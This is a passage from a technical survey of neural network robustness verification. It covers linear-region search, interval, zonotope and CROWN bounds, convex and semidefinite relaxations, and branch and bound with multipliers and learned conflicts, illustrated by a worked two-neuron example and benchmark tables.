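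When z is exactly zero, the certificate may specify either branch, because z and αz are both zero. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses the same convention for ReLUs, counting a neuron at zero as both active and inactive. Neighbouring regions then share their boundary, so no input falls between them.

This freedom applies only to the value at that one point. If the perturbation passes through the neuron, the choice of branch also affects the slope. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the second neuron receives zero and both branches give a margin of 1. For the perturbation (−0.1, 0.1), the identity branch gives 1.2, while the zero branch gives the correct margin of 1. The branch-stability radius at this input is zero, so a sign certificate alone proves nothing about nearby inputs. Somani's circuit avoids the problem because its perturbation enters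 after the last LeakyReLU, so each neuron needs a certified sign only at one fixed value per prompt.

### Training for larger regions

In a large network, the branch-stability radius is a minimum over thousands of neurons and is usually tiny. Croce and colleagues therefore added a penalty during training whenever a training point lay too close to the boundary of its linear region or to the decision boundary. The table gives the share of test images for which folding produced the exact ℓ₂ radius after this training.

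| Data | Network | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | One hidden layer of 1,024 | 1.12% | 99.97% |
| German traffic signs | Convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | One hidden layer of 1,024 | 0.37% | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| MNIST | One hidden layer of 1,024 | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.00% | 0.00% |

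The success on traffic signs did not carry over to the other datasets or to convolutional networks. But where folding can find exact radii, they are a good test of attacks. On a traffic-sign network trained with the penalty, a leading attack by Carlini and Wagner returned perturbations at least 10% larger than necessary for 18.5% of the test images.

The penalty also helps other verifiers, because moving region boundaries away from the data leaves fewer neurons unstable. Croce and colleagues ran the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, with a limit of two minutes per image. For an ordinary convolutional network, the verifier took almost 2,000 minutes and settled 1% of the images. For networks trained with the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the penalty raised the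 error on unperturbed images from 24.6% to 34.6%.

### Searching the neighbouring regions

A verifier can also continue past the first boundary without changing the network. On the other side, it updates the branch matrices, folds again and checks the new formula. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) turns this idea into an exact method called GeoCert. GeoCert keeps a queue of boundaries sorted by their distance from the input and removes the nearest one at each step. If that is a branch boundary, GeoCert crosses it and adds the new region's boundaries to the queue. If it is a decision boundary, its distance is the exact radius and the search ends.

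For the two-neuron network, the queue starts with the second neuron's boundary at distance 0.25, the decision boundary at 0.5 and the first neuron's boundary at 0.75. GeoCert crosses the nearest boundary into a new region and folds the margin there to x₁ + x₂. The only new boundary in that region is at distance 1, so the search reaches the decision boundary next and returns the true radius, 0.5, after visiting two regions.

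Jordan and colleagues prove that linear regions fit together face to face, so any path out of the explored area has to cross a boundary already in the queue. The search therefore cannot miss a closer decision boundary. For the same reason, the distance to each boundary removed from the queue is a certified radius, so an interrupted search still returns a useful bound.

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on two MNIST networks that distinguish ones from sevens, with 70 and 40 hidden neurons. In ℓ∞ it found the same average radii as mixed-integer programming, 0.191 and 0.187, but took 1.3 and 4.0 seconds per image, while mixed-integer programming took 0.9 and 0.7. On a third network, with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had better lower bounds, for instance 2.25 versus 2.0 in ℓ₂. Part of that lead comes from testing the mixed-integer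 solver only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

GeoCert spends much of its time computing the distance to each boundary, which is only a piece of a flat surface. In *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) instead use the dual-norm formula to compute the distance to the whole unbounded surface. This distance is never larger than the distance to the piece, so the search may visit unnecessary regions but cannot skip a necessary one. Graphics processors can also compute many such distances at once.

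At ε = 0.45 in the running example, the method crosses the second neuron's boundary, finds that the decision surface of the new region is 0.75 away, and certifies the network. If a decision surface is within ε, the method runs the network at the surface's nearest point. If the class changes or ties there, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise, the point lies outside the region where the formula holds, and the method returns "unknown" because another point on the surface could still be a counterexample.

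Fromherz and colleagues compared three methods on 100 images per network, using an ℓ₂ radius of ε = 0.25 and a time limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Network | Fast projections: median time (s) | Unknown | Timeouts | GeoCert: median time (s) | Timeouts | Mixed-integer: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.012 | 4 | 1 | 10.99 | 9 | 33 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 7.389 | 3 | 37 | over 120 | 80 | 100 |
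| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100, trained with the region penalty | 0.057 | 7 | 0 | over 120 | 50 | 100 |

The last network has 2,000 neurons, more than ten times as many as the one above it, yet its median time is over a hundred times shorter. Evidently, the size of the regions around the input can matter more than the number of neurons. The comparison favors fast projections in one respect, because mixed-integer solvers perform poorly in ℓ₂, where the problem is no longer linear.

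### Listing every region

When a network has few inputs, a program can compute all its regions in advance. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) represents a network exactly as a list of regions, each with its affine function. The paper's algorithm handles two-dimensional slices of the input space. It starts with one polygon and the identity function, then works through the layers and cuts a polygon wherever a neuron's input changes sign on it. If nothing needs cutting, the amount of computation grows only with the number of polygons and corners, but in the worst case it is exponential.

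The method produced exact maps of an aircraft collision-avoidance network's advice for every position of the other aircraft. One map showed a band where the other aircraft was behind and to the left, and the network advised a weak left turn, towards it. Such a map is a proof for the whole two-dimensional slice of inputs it shows, but not for inputs outside that slice. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions, so a two-dimensional slice contains very little of its perturbation box.

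Later programs list regions in more dimensions. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) crosses boundaries one layer at a time. The regions of one layer divide into separate pieces in the next, so many processors can work on them independently. For a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, Hyperlyve listed 39,835 regions in 8 seconds, while two earlier tools took 350 and 1,212 seconds. Almost none of the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of branches occur. A network with eight inputs and 512 ReLUs had 6.37 million regions. Hyperlyve listed them in about 16 minutes, and neither earlier tool finished within an hour.

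Yarbrough and colleagues use these lists to prove that control systems settle into a stable state. In one comparison, they gave the same stability properties to the top two verifiers of the 2026 competition, which treat the whole input domain as one problem. On epidemic models with seven to ten variables, both verifiers timed out after an hour, while Hyperlyve finished in just over three seconds. The networks had only three layers of eight neurons and came from Hyperlyve's own training loop. Even counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and building each region takes more computation as the number of inputs grows.

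*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids listing regions a query does not need. It keeps lower and upper bounds on the margin for each part of the input domain and introduces a branch boundary only where those bounds are too loose to decide the query. Where every relevant branch is settled, the bounds are equal and the folded formula is exact. If the method reaches its compute limit first, it returns "unknown". It can leave more regions unexplored when it can tightly bound the network while branches are still unsettled.

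## Bounding undecided branches: intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

When a perturbation can push a neuron across its threshold, no single affine formula describes the network on the whole perturbation set. Searching all the linear regions gives an exact answer but can take too long. A faster approach leaves the branch undecided and encloses the neuron's possible outputs in a simple set. The verifier carries these enclosures through the network and computes a lower bound on the margin, which certifies robustness if it is positive.

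The methods differ mainly in how much information they keep about the relations between neurons. The table gives their lower bounds on the margin of the two-neuron network.

| ε | Intervals | Symbolic intervals | Zonotopes and linear bounds | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

### Plain intervals

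Interval arithmetic stores only a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron. For the lower bound of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of every range with a positive weight and the high end of every range with a negative weight. The ReLU then acts on the two ends separately. The calculation takes little more computation than running the network twice.

At ε = 0.45, z₁ lies between 0.6 and 2.4 and z₂ between −0.4 and 1.4, so the second score lies between 0 and 1.4 and the margin is at least 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8. This bound combines two values that cannot occur together, because z₁ = 0.6 requires x₁ = 0.55 and z₂ = 1.4 requires x₁ = 1.45. For this network the bound equals 1 − 4ε, so intervals certify only radii below 0.25, half the true radius.

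### Symbolic intervals

ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound that are affine expressions in the network's inputs. When every branch is decided, this gives the same result as folding, so the bound at ε = 0.2 is exact. When a neuron is undecided, ReluVal replaces that neuron's expressions with plain numbers.

*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to other kinds of enclosure. It gives each undecided neuron a fresh symbol that ranges from zero to the neuron's upper bound. Later layers can still cancel this symbol against itself, but it is no longer connected to the input. At ε = 0.45 the margin becomes x₁ + x₂ − h₂ with h₂ anywhere from 0 to 1.4, which again gives −0.8. The bound is 0.5 at ε = 0.25 and drops abruptly to about zero as soon as the second neuron becomes unstable.

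Symbols help more in networks where many neurons stay on one branch. Yang and colleagues took one MNIST image, allowed every pixel of brightness at least 0.4 to become brighter, and bounded the score for the digit 7. They used Planet, a solver-based verifier, as the reference.

| Hidden layers | Intervals | Symbolic intervals | Planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 neurons | −24.6 to 17.8 | −6.8 to −0.5 | −5.7 to −2.1 |
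| 6 of 100 neurons | −1,200 to 1,144 | −386 to 366 | −14.5 to −1.4 |
| 9 of 200 neurons | −206,814 to 231,106 | −70,992 to 79,330 | no result in an hour |

Errors in one layer widen the ranges in the next, so even the symbolic bounds are useless for the deepest network.

Loose bounds can still speed up an exact solver by settling some branches in advance. Yang and colleagues passed their bounds to Reluplex on 25 collision-avoidance queries and cut its total time from 9.2 hours to 1.4. For one query, the printed results list a counterexample without the bounds and a proof of robustness with them, so at least one of those answers is wrong. Yang and colleagues mention that others had already traced false results from Reluplex to floating-point arithmetic.

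### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes every value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, each between −1 and 1. Neurons that share a symbol move together. At ε = 0.45, let x₁ = 1 + 0.45e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.45e₂. Then

z₁ = 1.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.45e₂  and  z₂ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ − 0.45e₂.

Affine layers lose nothing in this form. For an undecided ReLU with input range l to u, the verifier DeepZ (2018) encloses the function between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). The output is then a scaled copy of the old expression, plus a new noise symbol for the position between the lines. Here the slope is 1.4/1.8 ≈ 0.778, and

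h₂ = 0.778z₂ + 0.156 + 0.156e₃.

Subtracting this from z₁ gives a margin of 0.956 + 0.1e₁ + 0.8e₂ − 0.156e₃, whose minimum is −0.1. This bound is much better than −0.8 because most of the cancellation between the two neurons remains.

Yang and colleagues prove that intervals with symbols are more precise than zonotopes without them, but their proof assumes a zonotope method that discards all relations at an undecided neuron. DeepZ keeps these relations, so the proof does not contradict this result. Keeping them takes more computation, because every undecided neuron adds a symbol that must be propagated through all later layers.

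### Linear bounds and backward substitution

The two lines around a ReLU need not be parallel. ReLU is convex, so between l and u its graph lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, (l, 0) and (u, u). That line has slope u/(u − l) and is zero at z = l, which gives the upper bound

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU over the whole range joins its values at the two endpoints. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative.

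CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, works backwards through the network from the margin. For a lower bound on the margin, it replaces each activation's output with its lower line if the output's coefficient is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the affine layer underneath and repeats both steps until only the input remains. DeepPoly (2019) uses the same kind of bounds.

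For the last row of the table, the first neuron is stable, so h₁ = z₁. The second has l = −0.4, u = 1.4 and a coefficient of −1 in the margin, so it needs the upper line:

h₂ ≤ 1.4(z₂ + 0.4)/1.8 = (7/9)z₂ + 14/45.

Substituting z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (7/9)(x₁ − x₂) − 14/45 = (2/9)x₁ + (16/9)x₂ − 14/45.

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum over the box is 0.122 + 0.089 − 0.311 = −0.1, at x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 0.05. The same calculation for any ε from 0.25 to 0.75 gives 1.25 − 3ε, so linear bounds certify this network up to an ε of about 0.417. This works only if the verifier bounds the margin as a single quantity. Bounding the two scores separately gives 0.6 and 1.4, and their difference is again −0.8.

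In a deeper network, each undecided neuron needs its own l and u before CROWN can draw the lines. CROWN finds them by treating each neuron as the output of a smaller network. With m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³. The lines also change with ε, so finding a certified radius requires a search over ε.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines as upper and lower bounds. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN increased the average certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.0082 to 0.0100, and the time per image from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it increased the radius by 26%. CROWN also handles smooth activations such as tanh, which it bounds with tangents and lines between endpoints.

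### Choosing the lower slope

CROWN sets α to minimise the area between the lower line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, so α is 1 when u is at least |l| and 0 otherwise. Minimising the area does not always give the best bound.

At ε = 0.45, this rule sets α = 1 for the second neuron. For the second score alone, this gives the lower bound z₂ ≥ −0.4, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Plain intervals and α = 0 both give the correct minimum of 0. For the sum of the two scores, α = 1 is better because it gives the true minimum of 1.1, while α = 0 gives a bound of 0.6.

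α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), therefore adjusts the slopes for each query. It computes a bound with some initial slopes, calculates how the bound would change with each one, and moves them in the direction that raises it. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. The slopes used for the intermediate ranges l and u can be tuned for the final margin as well. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), this joint tuning can beat a typical linear-programming verifier.

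*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) measured four methods on the same one-input networks. The table gives the size of each computed output range divided by the size of the range found by sampling, so 1 is ideal.

| Method | 4 layers | 8 layers | Time for 8 layers (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.166 | 1.053 | 2.35 |
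| Zonotopes | 1.159 | 1.441 | different software |
| CROWN | 1.126 | 1.264 | 53.8 |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 1.002 | 4,330 |

These networks are well suited to intervals because each is the difference of two subnetworks without negative weights, and intervals are exact on each subnetwork. Still, CROWN's fixed rule gave looser bounds than plain intervals at eight layers. Tuning the slopes removed almost all of the excess but took 80 times as much computation.

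Tuning cannot improve the bound on the two-neuron network's margin at ε = 0.45. The bound uses the second neuron's upper line, which has no free slope, so α-CROWN also returns −0.1.

### What a bound proves

The soundness proofs for these methods use induction over the layers. If the enclosure before a layer contains every value the network can produce there, and the layer's rule never leaves out a possible result, then the enclosure after the layer also contains every possible value. The final enclosure therefore contains every possible output.

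A negative bound is inconclusive, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) also notes. At ε = 0.45 the linear bound is −0.1 and the network is robust, while at ε = 0.55 the bound is −0.4 and the network has a counterexample.

A soundness theorem covers a rule only as stated in the proof, and a small error in the rule can make it unsound. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) gives the upper line with u + l in the denominator instead of u − l. When |l| is larger than u, the printed line is not an upper bound. The paper's worked example uses the correct slopes, so the mistake is probably only in the text, but the same mistake in a program could produce false certificates.

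### Tracking the difference between two runs

The bounds so far apply around one input. Global robustness limits how much the output can change anywhere in the input domain when the input changes by at most δ. *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang et al., 2022) describes GROCET, which proves such limits by propagating the difference between an original and a perturbed run.

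Write Δz for the difference in a neuron's input and Δh for the difference in its output. In an affine layer the constants cancel, so the new difference is W times the old one. A ReLU never reverses or amplifies a change, so Δh always lies between 0 and Δz, wherever the original run was. If Δz ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, two straight lines enclose all the possibilities:

−l(Δz − u)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

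GROCET then substitutes backwards, as CROWN does. The paper mistakenly swaps these two lines, printing the upper one as the lower bound.

In the two-neuron network, both Δz₁ and Δz₂ range from −2δ to 2δ, and the lines become Δz/2 − δ and Δz/2 + δ. The change in the margin is therefore at least

(Δz₁/2 − δ) − (Δz₂/2 + δ) = Δx₂ − 2δ ≥ −3δ.

This one calculation certifies every input whose margin exceeds 3δ. At (1, 0.5), where the margin is 1, it certifies perturbations below 1/3. The local linear bound reached 0.417 there, but it must be recomputed for every new input. The true worst change in the margin is 2δ, so the global bound is also loose.

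Wang and colleagues tested GROCET on networks with 1,400 to more than 10,000 hidden neurons. Its bounds were much tighter than those of an earlier method based on mixed-integer programming, with similar running times. They also used the bound as a training penalty, which improved one CIFAR-10 network's certified global robustness more than tenfold but lowered its accuracy on test images.

### The convex relaxation barrier

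At ε = 0.45, a linear program that uses the whole triangle relaxation for each undecided ReLU returns −0.1, the same value as CROWN. The constraints h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) form this triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the function's graph between l and u.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers. A method that relaxes each activation separately, using only the range of its input, cannot give tighter bounds than the linear program with a triangle for every undecided ReLU. The same limit applies to methods that solve a dual problem, even when they start from the original network rather than a relaxation. These methods turn constraints into penalties and search for the penalties that give the best lower bound.

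To test whether the limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved these linear programs exactly, for the range of every hidden neuron and for the final margins. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives bounds on the share of MNIST test images that a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons misclassifies under attack.

| Training | ε | Errors found by PGD | Mixed-integer solver | Best possible layer-wise relaxation | Fast relaxation |
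|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Against a linear relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The mixed-integer results are ranges where the solver ran out of time on some images. For the network trained on attacks, the solver proved at least 27% more of the test set robust than the best relaxation could, so better linear bounds would not have closed the gap. The gap was small when training had targeted a linear relaxation, so the barrier is a serious obstacle mainly for networks trained without verification in mind.

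### Getting past the barrier

A verifier can exceed the limit by using more information than the range of each neuron's input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but uses the neuron's separate incoming values as well as their weighted sum.

The running example shows the benefit. At ε = 0.45, x₂ is at least 0.05 and x₁ at least 0.55. Since x₁ − 0.05 is positive and at least x₁ − x₂,

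h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ x₁ − 0.05.

The margin is then at least x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − 0.05) = x₂ + 0.05 ≥ 0.1, which is the true minimum. The triangle cannot express this inequality because its bounds depend on x₁ and x₂ only through z₂, which combines them.

Multi-neuron relaxations add inequalities that link the outputs of several neurons. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) lists kPoly and PRIMA among the strongest verifiers of this kind. Such an inequality can be derived by bounding a combination of outputs separately for every choice of branches and keeping the weakest bound. For h₁ − h₂ at ε = 0.45, the earlier case analysis gave lower bounds of 0.1 and 0.6, so h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0.1. In a larger network, this inequality could tighten the bounds on all later layers.

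The number of possible inequalities grows quickly with the number of neurons. Shmuel and Katz consider 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore choose only two or three neurons at a time, using an estimate of how much each would improve the output bounds. They added this method to Marabou, a solver-based verifier, and ran it on 344 MNIST robustness queries with a limit of 235 minutes per query.

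| Bounds before the search | Queries solved | Mean time per solved query (s) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly alone | 202 | 751 |
| Joint bounds for a few chosen neurons | 301 | 619 |
| Joint bounds for nearly all undecided neurons | 94 | 4,622 |

Computing joint bounds for nearly every neuron took up most of the time. The one exception was a network with multiplication and softmax layers, on which the most computationally intensive version solved all 36 queries, the selective one solved 29, and DeepPoly solved 10.

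### Semidefinite relaxations

The conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0 also describe a ReLU exactly, since the last one forces h to be 0 or z. Semidefinite relaxations collect the pairwise products of the variables in one matrix M, which makes the quadratic conditions linear in its entries. For a real run of the network, M equals vvᵀ, where v lists the variables together with the constant 1. The relaxation allows any symmetric M that satisfies the linear conditions and has aᵀMa ≥ 0 for every vector a. Because M contains products of different neurons' values, it keeps relations between neurons that are lost when each ReLU is relaxed to its own triangle.

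The matrix grows with the square of the number of variables, and the solving time grows even faster. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) adds that these bounds, though sharper than linear ones, loosen as networks get deeper, and that each competing class needs its own program.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, tighten the relaxation further. They represent each neuron by h and h − z, neither of which can be negative, and require every product in the matrix to be non-negative too. They show that for the two ReLUs in the running example, the extra conditions leave a strictly smaller set of possible outputs. On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, their method matched the exact answer in 95% of queries.

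These networks are tiny, and scaling up remains difficult. A standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues save memory by writing the matrix as the product of a thin factor and its transpose, but this makes the problem nonconvex. Their solver may stop at a local minimum, which is not a valid lower bound, so they need a separate proof that the minimum is global. Finding that proof currently requires solving another semidefinite program as large as the original.

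For perturbations measured in Euclidean length, some of the benefit is available with much less computation. A box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, a factor of 28 for an MNIST image. Methods that store a range for each neuron therefore cover many combinations of values that no allowed perturbation can produce.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) intersects the box with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. It derives linear bounds from a semidefinite relaxation over this smaller set, then substitutes backwards as before. Weight matrices usually tilt an ellipsoid, and enclosing the tilted shape in an upright one can add a lot of empty space. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape. It replaces the semidefinite condition, which is slow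 to check, with a stricter one that graphics processors can check quickly. The table gives the share of test images each method certified. The last column is the share that survived PGD, which no sound verifier can exceed.

| Network | ℓ₂ radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Tilted shapes | Tilted shapes with splitting | Survived PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, trained to limit its sensitivity | 0.3 | 0% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 84% |
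| MNIST, small convolutional, trained on attacks | 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, trained on attacks | 32/255 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |

Chiu and colleagues also tried a crude bound, the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a perturbation. It certified 77% of images for the first network and none for the other two. The high scores in the first row are therefore due more to that network's training than to the relaxation. The other two rows are better evidence for keeping the tilted shapes, although a sizeable share of CIFAR-10 images remains neither certified nor successfully attacked.

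## Using branch constraints: splitting, multipliers and learned conflicts

At ε = 0.45, the linear bound on the two-neuron network's margin is −0.1, while the true minimum is 0.1. The whole gap comes from the second neuron, whose branch is undecided. Branch and bound closes the gap by treating that neuron's two branches as separate cases.

### Branch and bound

The algorithm keeps a list of subproblems, which at first contains only the original query, and repeats three steps:

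1. It takes a subproblem from the list and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that subproblem contains no counterexample and needs no more work.
2. If the bound is zero or negative, the algorithm runs the network on a promising input, such as the one where the bound is lowest. If that input is a counterexample, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, it chooses an unstable neuron and adds two cases to the list. In the active case the neuron's input is at least zero, and in the inactive case it is at most zero.

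When the list is empty, the proved cases together cover the whole perturbation set, so the network is robust.

In the running example, splitting on the second neuron gives the two cases worked by hand earlier. The margin is 2x₂ ≥ 0.1 in the active case and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.6 in the inactive case. This split certifies the network for every ε below 0.5, whereas a single linear relaxation certifies it only up to about 0.417.

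The method is complete for ReLU networks because each split fixes one neuron, so no path through the tree of cases is longer than the number of unstable neurons. At the end of a path, every neuron is fixed and a single linear program, which must include the branch constraints, settles the case. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard version of the algorithm that reports a violation if the bound is still negative once every neuron is fixed. That is correct only if the final bound is exact, because a bound that ignores the branch constraints could be negative due to an input that belongs to another case.

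Each unproved case produces two more, so in the worst case the tree still reaches all 2ⁿ combinations of branches. Good bounds stop most paths much earlier. For five image classifiers with at least 512 ReLUs each, Ren and colleagues list trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems. Mixed-integer solvers solve a linear program at each step. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN's adjustable slopes with splitting, instead compute fast linear bounds for many subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

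### Adding the constraint to the bound

The bound of 0.6 in the inactive case comes from the input (0.55, 0.05), which belongs to the active case because the second neuron receives 0.5 there. The bound is valid but unnecessarily low, because the calculation replaces the ReLU with zero without enforcing the constraint that x₁ − x₂ is at most zero. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, note that splitting a neuron may therefore fail to tighten linear bounds.

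β-CROWN (2021) puts the constraint back with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Wherever x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the product β(x₁ − x₂) is also at most zero, so adding it can only lower the expression:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 + β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂.

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore a valid lower bound for the inactive case, whatever the multiplier. With β = 0, the bound is 0.6. With β = 1, the expression becomes 2x₁, whose minimum is 1.1, the exact answer. With β = 2, the bound drops to 0.7, which is still sound but looser. In the active case, the best multiplier is zero because the worst inputs have x₂ = 0.05 and already satisfy that case's constraint.

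In this query, both cases had positive bounds even without multipliers. Multipliers matter more for the related query of whether the sum of the two scores always exceeds 1. Before any split, a lower line of slope 1 gives a lower bound of 1.1 on the sum. After a split without multipliers, the bound in the inactive case falls to 0.6, even though the split adds information. Setting the multiplier β to 1 restores the bound of 1.1.

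The same step works for a neuron deep inside a network. When backward substitution reaches the neuron's input z, the verifier adds β to the coefficient of z in the inactive case and subtracts β in the active case, then continues towards the network's input. β-CROWN adjusts these multipliers together with the slopes α to raise the bound. It can stop at any time because every non-negative β gives a sound bound.

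### Tightening the rest of the network

Verifiers usually compute the ranges l and u of the hidden neurons once, before the first split, because recomputing them for every subproblem is too slow. Those ranges therefore don't reflect the constraints that splitting adds later. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates the ranges with little computation.

Suppose a neuron's linear bound is a·x + c, the input box has centre x̂ and half-widths εⱼ, and the new constraint is g·x + h ≤ 0. For a multiplier β, the bound is

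D(β) = (a + βg)·x̂ − Σⱼ |aⱼ + βgⱼ| εⱼ + c + βh.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the largest value of D over β ≥ 0 is the exact minimum under the constraint. D is concave and piecewise linear, with breakpoints where some aⱼ + βgⱼ is zero, so the program only has to sort the breakpoints and find where D stops rising. In the inactive case above, D is 0.6 + 0.5β up to β = 1 and 1.5 − 0.4β after that.

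With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. Gurobi, even when limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds to compute bounds of similar accuracy.

A faster variant uses the constraint to shrink the input box. In the inactive case x₁ ≤ x₂, so x₁ cannot exceed 0.95 and x₂ cannot be below 0.55, which puts both coordinates between 0.55 and 0.95. The verifier then re-evaluates its existing linear bounds over this smaller box. For one example network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation. The bounds can be looser because the smaller box still includes points that violate the constraint, with x₁ − x₂ as high as 0.4.

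The bound on the margin can also serve as a constraint. At ε = 0.45, the previous section's linear bound was (2/9)x₁ + (16/9)x₂ − 14/45. A counterexample can exist only where this expression is zero or negative, which limits x₁ to between 0.55 and 1 and x₂ to between 0.05 and about 0.106. In that region the second neuron's input is at least 0.44, so the neuron is active and the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. Clipping the input region in this way therefore certifies the example without any splits.

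Zhou and colleagues report that adding clipping to α,β-CROWN reduces the number of subproblems, though not necessarily the running time, by up to 96% on real benchmarks.

### Cuts and learned conflicts

When a verifier proves a case, it can record the combination of branches that led there as a conflict, meaning that no counterexample takes all of those branches. Inputs that take them all may exist, but the network still makes the right decision on them, so a conflict depends on the query as well as the network.

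A conflict can become a linear inequality, called a cut, which removes part of the relaxation without removing any counterexample. Let r be a variable between 0 and 1 for each neuron, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. If no counterexample has neurons 1 and 2 active and neuron 3 inactive, then

r₁ + r₂ − r₃ ≤ 1.

This cut excludes only (1, 1, 0) from the eight combinations of zeros and ones. It applies throughout the tree, including in subproblems that have not split on those neurons. α,β-CROWN derives cuts of this form with a method called BICCOS.

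Alternatively, the verifier can pass its conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that solves constraints on yes/no variables. If a conflict involves three branches and two already hold, the solver assigns the third neuron to its other branch. NeuralSAT, a verifier modelled on SAT solvers, bases its search on this kind of learning.

Short conflicts are more useful because they apply to more cases. A path may contain 20 decisions when the proof needed only three. PICID, the method in Marabou, identifies the needed decisions with the Farkas lemma. By this lemma, an infeasible system of linear constraints always has a weighted combination that is plainly contradictory, such as 0 ≥ 1. PICID can leave out of the conflict any decisions that contribute nothing to the combination.

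Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, look for forced branches and implications between neurons before the search starts. Their program fixes each unstable neuron to each of its branches in turn and computes quick bounds. If the bounds rule out one branch, the neuron must be on the other. If fixing one neuron determines the branch of a second, the program records the implication. It later uses these implications to shorten conflicts by removing decisions that follow from the others.

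They added this to the current versions of both verifiers, which already learn conflicts. Each pair below gives the number without the addition before the arrow and the number with the addition after it. The means cover the queries that ended in a certificate.

| Verifier and networks | Certificates | Timeouts | Mean subproblems | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, collision avoidance | 99 → 124 | 40 → 15 | 1,724 → 795 | 142.2 → 75.6 |
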